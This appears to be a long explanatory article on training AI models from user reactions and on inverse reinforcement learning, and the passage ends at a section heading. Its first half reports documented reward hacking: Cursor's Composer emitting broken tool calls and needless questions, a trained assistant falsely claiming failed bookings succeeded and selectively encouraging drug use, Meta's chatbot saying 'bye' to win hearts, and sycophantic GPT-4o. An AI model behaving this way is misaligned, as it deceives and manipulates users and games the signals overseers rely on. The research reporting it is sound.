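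Cursor chose the 25% threshold itself. It implies that one accepted suggestion makes up for the annoyance of three rejected ones, and a record of acceptances and rejections doesn't show whether programmers agree. The reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

The method needs on-policy data, meaning reactions to suggestions that the current model made, because each update's calculation is correct only for those suggestions. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users, collects their reactions and updates the model again. Each of these steps takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

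The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accept roughly as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests. Almost all of the improvement comes from showing fewer suggestions that programmers reject.

### Retraining an agent every five hours

Cursor's other model, Composer, is an agent that carries out whole coding tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Much of its training takes place in simulations. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on realistic coding tasks, with a main reward for the quality of the solution and smaller ones for coding style and communication. But Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a programmer's computer is much easier to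 simulate than the programmer, so they add a stage of training on real users.

Cursor starts each cycle with billions of tokens from people using the current version of its model. It turns their reactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version. If nothing has got significantly worse, it releases that version. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version in training. The rewards are noisy, and each update needs a large batch of data to make any progress.

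Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving some users the retrained model and others the old one. The rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence than an accepted suggestion, because the programmer has had time to test it and remove it. Still, the improvements are small, and Cursor gives no margins of error. The measures also probably overlap with the rewards used in training, so improving them doesn't show that the code got better in other ways.

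Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, which Composer has to write in a set format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. A discarded example doesn't change the model, but a failed attempt makes whatever the model did less likely. On hard tasks, training therefore makes genuine attempts less likely and broken calls more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

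Composer also gamed the reward by asking the user to clarify the request, which let it put off risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Tab's reward deliberately creates a similar incentive, since showing nothing is better than showing a suggestion that will probably be rejected. But someone who asks an agent to change their code usually wants the change. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalize unnecessary ones. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

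### Is every hack a bug report?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on real users increases the risk of reward hacking, but argue that it also makes hacks harder to get away with. They say each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report", because real users are trying to get something done and will object if it doesn't work. In a simulation, by contrast, a model that cheats just gets a higher score.

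Cursor's own examples don't support the idea that a hack works as a bug report very well. Cursor caught the unnecessary questions through its own monitoring. When tool calls were broken, users may well have noticed that the task had failed, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the users' reactions never affected the reward. A hack works as a bug report only if the user notices the fault and reacts to it, and the reaction is still in the data when training starts.

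Many faults in code are hard to notice, so an edit with a security hole can stay in the code and count as a success. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, created a similar situation with a booking assistant. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one example, the assistant tried to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. With training, it stopped mentioning the error and learned to say that the booking had gone through. A real traveller would discover the failed booking only after giving the rating.

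Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Judging finished results should expose more faults, though not bugs that take a month to appear.

A reward for a finished result also gives little information about any one step. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added hints for individual steps, much like the directive signal in OpenClaw-RL. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the hint lists the available tools. Reward hacking also increased with the release, in May 2026, and Cursor attributed the increase to training on synthetic tasks. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it found these problems with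 "agentic monitoring tools". Cursor had to rely on monitoring because synthetic tasks have no users to complain.

The behaviour of Cursor's users now affects other models too. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Verdict, 2026). A training data summary from xAI, SpaceX's AI division, lists anonymized Cursor workflow data among the material used to train its general-purpose model Grok 4.6.

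### Correcting for who copies and when

Users also leave no trace of many outputs they like. In the model of copying that Wang and colleagues use, the chance of liking a response and the chance of acting on it multiply:

P(copy) = P(like) × P(act)

Suppose users like 60% of an assistant's code and 60% of its factual answers. They copy 30% of the code they like, because they have to put it in a file to use it, but only 5% of the factual answers they like, because they usually just read them.

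| | Code | Factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that users like | 60% | 60% |
| Liked responses that users copy | 30% | 5% |
| All responses that users copy | 18% | 3% |
| Copy rate divided by the chance of acting | 60% | 60% |
| Uncopied responses that users liked | 51% | 59% |

A reward model trained on the raw copy rates would score code six times as high as facts, and a policy trained on that reward could learn to put code where nobody wanted it. Dividing each copy rate by the chance of acting recovers the true 60%. The last row shows that users also liked more than half of the responses they didn't copy.

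The difficulty is that no log contains the 30% and the 5%. Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, tries to estimate them. It adds two small networks to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. One estimates L, the chance that the user likes a response, and the other estimates a, the chance that they act. The method assumes that every copied response was liked. An uncopied one might have been liked by someone who didn't act, disliked by someone who would have acted, or disliked by someone who wouldn't have acted anyway. From the current estimates, the chance that the user liked it is

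P(like | no copy) = L(1 − a) / (1 − La)

For a factual answer with L = 0.6 and a = 0.05, this is 0.57/0.97, or 0.59. Training then treats the answer as 59% a good example and 41% a bad one. It also updates the estimate of a in the same way, then recalculates the chances and repeats.

Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss equals, on average, the loss from training on users' true preferences, provided the estimated chances are correct. This condition is hard to meet because copying data alone determine only the product of L and a. A 3% copy rate could mean that 60% of users like an answer and 5% of those users copy it, or that 5% like it and 60% of those copy it. Suppose the second pair is wrong but the method starts from it. It calculates that users liked 2.06% of the uncopied answers. Adding the copied ones gives 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0206 = 0.05, the same value of L it started with,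 so repeating the calculation never corrects the mistake. Distinguishing the two cases requires other information. The networks may learn some of it by comparing different kinds of response, or the developer could ask a random sample of users whether they liked the answer.

To test ImplicitRM, the researchers took three datasets with explicit ratings, hid the ratings and simulated which responses users would copy. They then checked how well each reward model recovered the ratings. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the ratings that each reward model explains.

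| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied responses count as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Existing methods that allow for liked but uncopied responses already achieve most of the improvement. Correcting for these responses matters most when users seldom copy. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the simplest method was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of the responses they liked, but 0.10 when they copied 90%. When the reward models were used to train Qwen 2.5 7B to refuse harmful requests, its score on one safety benchmark, HarmBench, was 0.84 with the simplest reward model, 0.91 with the best competitor and 0.93 with ImplicitRM.

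However, the simulation leaves out the problem in the example of code and facts, because every liked response had the same chance of being copied, whatever it was about. The results therefore show that ImplicitRM copes well with missing negative examples, but not that it can correct for differences in how often people act on different kinds of response.

### A reaction people leave on the way out

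Meta has tried training on a rare reaction from real users without any such correction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji, or "Love reaction", that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers chose this signal partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week later. They trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart, and counted every message without one as a negative example.

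Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when real users tried each version. The researchers then trained Llama 3 70B on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and tested three versions on at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on the reward for hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
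|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is well beyond chance, but it amounts to only 280 extra hearts per million messages. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation, and the responses became more cheerful.

The last column shows a reward hack caused by selection bias. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. Saying goodbye makes people more likely to react, even if they don't like the message more. In the worst cases, the version with the highest weight responded to unclear messages by repeatedly saying goodbye. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

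In the copying example, the policy can get more reward by raising either the chance that people like a response or the chance that they act. A good estimate of the chance of acting would remove the second incentive. Han and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy: reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. Another bias was that the reward model gave low scores to correct refusals, because people rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering the training data hardly helped, and they relied on their safety reward to deal with this bias.

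### Chips and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that even if a developer could correct for all of this and knew exactly what users liked at the time, that might not be what users want. Their example is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without thinking. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

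Their subject is online platforms, and they assume that the platform only wants its users to be happy, so that greed can't explain what goes wrong. Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the model takes the reflective side's preferences as the real ones. The user looks at one item after another. While the reflective side is interested, each item is worth v on average and costs W, the value of doing something else with the time. After each item, it is still interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, the user leaves unless the latest item triggers an impulse to see one more, which happens with probability p. The averages are

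items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the time when the user wants to be there, and the second covers the time when they can't stop. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away. Here is an example with v = 1.5 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
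| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| As hard to stop as users will put up with | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |

A platform can lengthen the average visit from five items to six either by making the content interesting for longer or by making it harder to stop. The first change helps the user and the second hurts them, but a platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell which it has made. If it keeps making the content harder to stop, visits get longer until they are worth nothing to the user. If it goes further, the user quits altogether, and the platform will have seen only rising engagement until then.

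Whether people come back is better evidence, because in this model the reflective side decides whether to visit. But users would return in both of the middle rows, so return visits don't distinguish those rows either. More of the same data won't help, because the impulse always pushes in the same direction and doesn't average out as random errors would.

Kleinberg and colleagues accept that engagement can sometimes be a good guide to benefit. Content that is hard to stop can also be more valuable, and in one of their examples engagement and benefit rise together up to a point before they diverge. Their argument also depends on the judgement that a person's real preferences are those of the reflective self. They show that engagement and benefit can diverge, but they don't measure how often this happens in real products. The practical lesson for training an AI system is to prefer signals that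 people give after some thought. An edit that is still in the code a week later is probably closer to what the programmer wants than a suggestion accepted in the middle of typing.

### Learning which users to manipulate

The chips problem gets worse if the system can change its behaviour to suit each person. Williams and colleagues tested this in the booking assistant and three other settings. They used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad, and repeatedly collected ratings and trained on them.

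In the therapy setting, simulated users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings to responses that encouraged them to give in. The model gave sensible advice at first but began encouraging the users within a few rounds. In another setting, it learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. In the last setting, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup was unrealistic, because users who went ahead always had a good experience and rated the model more highly afterwards.

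Most real people would presumably object to a therapist who encouraged them to take drugs. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which most users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, the model learned to recognise them from background details in the prompt and encouraged them, while giving everyone else proper advice. The prompts hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such hints. The model gets the highest average reward by treating each group in the way that group approves of, and the same incentive produces useful personalisation. Paid annotators are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually knows nothing about who will rate its responses.

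The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Mixing in standard safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, hardly reduced the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved scores on tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem. When 2% of users were open to manipulation, the trained model scored no worse than the original. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting it led to a subtler deception. The model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead tried to talk users out of booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

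These experiments show what training can do when some users reward harmful behaviour, but they don't measure how many real users reward it. The researchers simulated all the users and wrote their preferences into the prompts. The models were also small by current standards, though the largest, Gemma 2 27B, behaved in the same way.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A milder version of the problem reached ChatGPT's users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later.

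OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have contributed to the sycophancy of a model update. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Unlike copying a response or keeping an edit, a rating is an explicit judgement, but users choose whether to give one and usually do so straight after reading the response. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no test of the update with the ratings removed, so it isn't clear how much of the sycophancy they caused.

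Before release, the update's automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The episode somewhat supports Cursor's argument about bug reports, since OpenAI recognised the fault within two days of full release, partly from user feedback. But users' approval had also helped the update pass testing. A person may enjoy one flattering answer, and the problem becomes clear only over many conversations.

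OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before future releases and would block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even when users' ratings looked good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That fits Kleinberg and colleagues' argument, but long-term signals are harder to train on. Han and colleagues found it much harder to predict from individual responses whether a user will come back than whether they will leave a heart.

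## How does inverse reinforcement learning recover a reward from expert behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations of people doing a task and searches for a reward that would explain their behaviour. Copies, hearts and thumbs-up ratings, by contrast, are reactions to a model's output. Researchers developed IRL mainly on driving and simulated robots, where the possible actions are easier to list than all the emails someone could have written.

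### A task with the reward missing

The usual starting point is a Markov decision process, which describes a task that takes many steps. It has five parts:

- the states s that the agent can be in, such as the road segment a car is on
- the actions a available in each state, such as turning left
- the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
- the reward R(s) for being in each state
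- a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, however the agent got there. The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average:

V(π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one.

Reinforcement learning takes all five parts and searches for the policy with the highest value. In IRL, the learner has every part except the reward, along with a set of expert demonstrations, and must find a reward under which the expert's behaviour scores well. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) traces the problem to 1964, when Rudolf Kálmán posed it for control systems.

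Writing a reward by hand is hard. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward for driving has to weigh safe distances against speed, lane changes and much else. They could both drive, but they did not believe they could choose those weights with any confidence, and showing someone how to drive is easier than choosing them.

### Why not copy the actions?

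The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each state. SFT is behavioural cloning for text, with tokens as the actions. But demonstrations cover only the situations that experts get into. If a driving policy trained this way drifts towards the kerb, its training data contains no examples of steering back, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations in that data.

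Barnes and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell that the loss from cloning can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a cloned policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each step, never recovers, and loses a point for every step from the mistake onwards. It loses 4.9 points on average over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the loss. A policy that made mistakes at the same rate but recovered at once would lose an average of only 0.1 points over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

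A reward helps because it also applies to states that the expert never visited. If the reward penalises being off the road, a learner that practises will learn how to get back on. Sun and van der Schaar explain that this requires an environment to practise in, such as a simulator. A learner with only a fixed set of demonstrations can't try actions the expert never took, and its errors can still build up.

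Arora and Doshi (2018) note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward can also transfer when a slight change in the environment makes a learned policy unusable. For example, if a commuter's usual bridge closes, knowing how many extra minutes they would drive to avoid a toll helps to find another route, while a record of their past turns doesn't.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, question whether the reward is worth learning. Researchers often judge IRL by how well the final policy imitates the expert, and if imitation is the only goal, learning a reward first is indirect and takes extra computation. The main methods differ in whether they produce a reward that is reusable elsewhere.

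| Method | What it finds | Reusable reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programme (2000) | A reward under which the expert's actions are the best available | Yes |
| Feature matching (2004) | Policies that do about as well as the expert | Not guaranteed |
| Bayesian IRL (2007) | A probability for every possible reward | Yes |
| Maximum-entropy IRL (2008) | The reward that makes the demonstrations most probable | Yes |
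| GAIL (2016) | A policy that a discriminator can't tell from the expert | No |
| AIRL (2017) | A reward and a policy together | Yes, if the reward depends only on the state |

### Making the expert's actions the best ones

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, begin with a perfect expert whose whole policy the learner knows. Let V(s) be the value of following that policy from state s. If the expert's action a* is the best one in every state, it must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to:

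Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a

Once the expert's policy is fixed, V is a weighted sum of the rewards, so the conditions are linear inequalities. Standard software can solve these even when there are many.

Suppose a driver on a two-lane road always moves to the right lane and stays there. With γ = 0.9, the right lane is worth 10R(right) and the left lane is worth R(left) + 9R(right), so the condition reduces to R(right) ≥ R(left). Rewards of 1 for the right lane and 0 for the left satisfy it, as do 100 and −100. Rewards of 0 for both lanes also satisfy it, even though they give the driver no reason to prefer either lane.

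To choose among the rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal, Ng and Russell look for the one that maximises the gap in value between the expert's action and the next best action, summed over all states. They also cap the size of each state's reward and subtract a penalty, λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. The gaps and absolute values can be rewritten in linear form, so the problem becomes a linear programme, in which both the objective and the constraints are linear.

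On the two-lane road, with rewards capped at 1, the programme maximises 2[R(right) − R(left)] − λ[|R(right)| + |R(left)|]. The solution is 1 for the right lane and −1 for the left when λ is below 2, and zero for both when λ is above 2. The driver's behaviour determines only which lane is better, because the size of the difference depends on the cap and penalty the programmer chose.

Imperfect behaviour causes more trouble. If the driver stays in the left lane even once, a learner that assumes every action is optimal must rate staying as highly as moving. It must then set the two rewards equal, however many times the driver has sensibly changed lanes. Ng and Russell also describe an algorithm that needs only sample trajectories, not the full policy, but it too assumes that the expert acts optimally.

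### Matching the expert's averages

Abbeel and Ng allow the expert to be suboptimal and do not try to recover the true reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). For a car, the features might indicate its lane and whether it is touching another car. Let μ(π) be the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π. The value of the policy is then w · μ(π), so two policies with the same expected totals have the same value, whatever the weights are.

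This gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on knowing w. If the weights have length at most 1 and the learner's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, then

|w · μ(π) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

The algorithm to get there alternates between guessing weights and learning policies:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
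3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds depends on the number of features and the accuracy required, but not on the number of states. The algorithm produces several policies. Either a person picks one, or the system chooses one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature values close to the expert's.

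They tested it in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately terrible, and the algorithm imitated all five. Four of the styles show what it learned about collisions:

| Driving style | Time in collision: driver | Time in collision: learned policy | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids other cars | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
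| Hits as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Drives off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Stays in the middle lane and ignores other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

Counting collisions could not have distinguished the last two drivers, because both spent the same share of the time in collisions. One aimed at the other cars, while the second ignored them. For the driver who aimed at cars, collisions got a larger weight than any lane. For the driver who ignored them, the weight on collisions was about 1% of the weight on the middle lane.

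The weights are not guaranteed to be this sensible, as Abbeel and Ng say. Their proof concerns how well the policy does, and a policy can match the expert's totals even if the algorithm found it with the wrong weights. The proof also requires the right list of features. If drivers care about scenery and the list leaves it out, a policy can match every total on the list and still take routes they dislike.

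### Giving every reward a probability

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep all the rewards that might explain the behaviour and work out how probable each one is. They model the expert with Boltzmann choice at every step:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α · Q*(s, a))

Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, and α plays the same role as the rationality coefficient κ. Multiplying these probabilities over all observed steps, and then by a prior probability for R, gives the posterior probability of R up to a constant. The earlier example, in which a learner decided whether a user liked short emails, used the same calculation with only two candidate rewards.

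A lapse now counts as weak evidence against a reward instead of contradicting it. If the two lanes have rewards of 1 and −1 and α = 1, a driver in the left lane stays there 14% of the time, so seeing a driver stay once makes those rewards less probable without ruling them out.

The prior can also encode what the developer already knows, for example that most states in a task have rewards near zero. Under one such prior, and with a perfect expert whose policy is fully known, the most probable reward is the one that Ng and Russell's method returns. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the average of all rewards, weighted by probability. The value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward, so the best policy for the average reward also loses the least value, on average, given what the learner still doesn't know.

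That average is hard to compute because there are infinitely many rewards. Their algorithm moves from one reward to another by slightly changing one state's reward at a time, and it tends to move towards more probable rewards. Each change may alter the optimal policy, which the algorithm then has to work out again. It saves time by adjusting the previous policy, but every step still involves planning. In simulated tasks with 10 to 1,000 states and near-optimal experts, it recovered the true reward more accurately than Ng and Russell's method.

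### Choosing whole routes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to modelling the expert one action at a time. Suppose three routes to a destination are equally good, and two of them share the same first road. An action-by-action model gives the two roads at the first junction equal probability, because both lead to equally good routes. It therefore predicts that the driver will take the separate route on 50% of trips and each of the other two on 25%, although the driver likes all three equally.

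Their solution is to apply Boltzmann choice to whole trajectories. If f(τ) lists the feature totals along trajectory τ, such as its minutes and tolls, then

P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the exponentials for every possible trajectory. Routes with equal rewards now get equal probabilities wherever they branch. This formula also deals with a gap in Abbeel and Ng's method, which is that many different patterns of behaviour can have the same feature averages. It picks the one with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions.

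To learn the weights, the method makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. Their average log-probability is

L(w) = w · f_expert − log Z(w)

and the slope of log Z(w) is the average of the features under the current model. The gradient is therefore

∇L(w) = f_expert − f_policy

that is, the expert's feature averages minus the policy's. If the policy takes more toll roads than the expert does, the update lowers the weight on tolls. Learning stops when the averages match, which means that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too. When actions have predictable results, L has a single peak, so learning can't get stuck on a poor answer.

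### What is a toll worth?

Suppose drivers can choose between three routes across a city:

| Route | Minutes | Tolls | Share of drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 50% |
| B | 30 | 0 | 40% |
| C | 40 | 1 | 10% |

Routes A and C both have one toll, so only the 20-minute difference can explain why five times as many drivers take A. Taking logarithms, −20 · w(minute) = log 5 = 1.609, so each minute has a weight of −0.0805. A is also 10 minutes faster than B, which adds 0.805 to its reward relative to B's. Without its toll, A would be e^0.805, or 2.2, times as popular as B. It is only 1.25 times as popular, and log 1.25 is 0.223, so the weight on a toll is 0.223 − 0.805 = −0.582.

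Avoiding a toll is therefore worth 0.582/0.0805 = 7.2 minutes to these drivers. No driver stated this figure or chose directly between a toll and seven minutes. The weights assume that κ = 1. If drivers are less reliable than that, the true weights are larger, but their ratio is still 7.2.

A computer would reach the same answer by following the gradient. The drivers average 26 minutes and 0.6 tolls. With both weights at zero, the policy uses each route a third of the time:

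| | Weight per minute | Weight per toll | Average minutes | Average tolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 0.667 |
| After one step of size 0.01 | −0.040 | −0.001 | 27.4 | 0.684 |
| At the end | −0.0805 | −0.582 | 26.0 | 0.600 |

The first step hardly changes the weight on tolls, because the policy's average number of tolls is already close to the drivers'. But once minutes count against a route, the policy chooses A more often, and its average rises because A has a toll. Later steps lower the toll weight to compensate.

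Suppose the city opens a toll-free road that takes 25 minutes. The learned weights predict that 37% of drivers will use it. The old shares alone can't predict this, because they cover only the roads that were already open.

The example also shows why maximum entropy is needed in larger problems. With three routes, only one set of shares matches the drivers' averages. If there is also a fourth route that takes 30 minutes and has a toll, many sets match. For example, shares of 50%, 40%, 10% and 0% average 26 minutes and 0.6 tolls, and so do shares of 40%, 40%, 0% and 20%. The maximum-entropy model gives shares of about 44%, 40%, 4% and 13%.

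### Taxis, and the problem of luck

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments and far too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to count how often the policy would use each road.

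After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the models predicted the remaining routes from their start and end points. The maximum-entropy model's most likely route covered at least 90% of the driver's actual route on 53.0% of trips. The figure was 43.1% for predicting the fastest route, 46.6% for a maximum-margin method, and 50.4% for the step-by-step Boltzmann model used in Bayesian IRL. Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning a reward, and a smaller part came from modelling whole routes instead of individual steps.

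Turning left on a road reliably takes the car left, but the outcomes of some actions depend on chance. For these cases, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that multiplies the exponential of each trajectory's reward by the probability of its random events. They assume that chance has little effect on behaviour, and where that is false, the approximation can be badly wrong. For example, a gamble that pays 10 once in a hundred times and otherwise nothing is worth only 0.1 on average, but the formula predicts that people are 81 times as likely to take it as a certain reward of 1. This happens because e^10 is so large, and the formula in effect treats people as able to choose the lucky outcome.

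Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, avoids this by letting each choice depend only on what the person knows at the time. Under it, the person is 0.41 times as likely to choose the gamble as the certain reward. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe maximum causal entropy as the most popular formulation of IRL.

### Learning by fooling a discriminator

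Computing the gradient requires the policy's feature averages, which change whenever the weights do. An algorithm can recalculate them quickly for a road network, but for a simulated robot with dozens of joints, each recalculation may take a full run of reinforcement learning.

Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) avoids this inner loop. They prove that running maximum causal entropy IRL with no restrictions on the reward, and then reinforcement learning on the recovered reward, produces a policy that takes each action in each state as often as the expert does. A learner can therefore aim to match these frequencies directly.

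GAIL trains a policy alongside a discriminator D(s, a), which estimates the probability that a state and action came from the learner and not the expert. The discriminator tries to make the following expression large, and the policy tries to make it small:

E_policy[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which rewards the policy for spreading probability across actions. In practice, the policy gets a reward of −log D for each action, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the action came from the learner. An action with a 90% probability of coming from the learner gets a reward of 0.11, and one with a 90% probability of coming from the expert gets 2.30. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the discriminator.

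On physics-based control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even from a few demonstrations. On the hardest task, making a simulated humanoid walk, it matched the expert at every dataset size tested, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning did better on a simple reaching task, where it needed fewer demonstrations. Ho and Ermon also found that GAIL needs many simulator steps, about as many as training the expert from the true reward.

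Once a policy trained with GAIL behaves exactly like the expert, the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 every time. Every action then earns the same reward of 0.69, so a new robot trained on that reward would learn nothing.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, get round this by building the policy's own probabilities into the discriminator. In their method, AIRL, the discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the expert, and has to take the form

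D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)]

At the end of training, D is still 0.5 everywhere, but that now requires exp f(s, a) = π(a | s), so f(s, a) equals the log-probability that the expert takes action a in state s. If the expert turns left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time, f is −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right, so f retains the expert's preference for turning left.

A reward like this still describes the expert's habits more than their goal. Suppose the expert reaches a target by going left around a wall. Then f gives a high score to going left, and if someone moves the wall so that the way through is on the right, the reward keeps sending the agent into the wall. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

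f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward to keep, and it depends only on the state. The h terms measure how promising each state is, which reflects progress through this maze. They help the agent learn, but removing them doesn't change the best policy, so a developer can discard them. Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward, up to a constant, when actions have predictable results, the true reward also depends only on the state, and the states are suitably connected.

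Their harder test used a four-legged robot called an ant. AIRL first learned a reward from an ant that ran normally. The researchers then shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs and trained a new policy on that reward. The ant learned to turn around and crawl with its back legs, and scored 130. The policy that GAIL learned on the healthy ant scored −59 and didn't move forward. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, so AIRL's reward was useful but much less effective than the true one.

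AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well when nothing changed between training and testing. Making the reward depend only on the state can also lower performance. On Half-Cheetah, a task with a running robot, it cut AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892. A developer who wants only to imitate the expert has little reason to restrict the reward this way.

### Routes for the whole world

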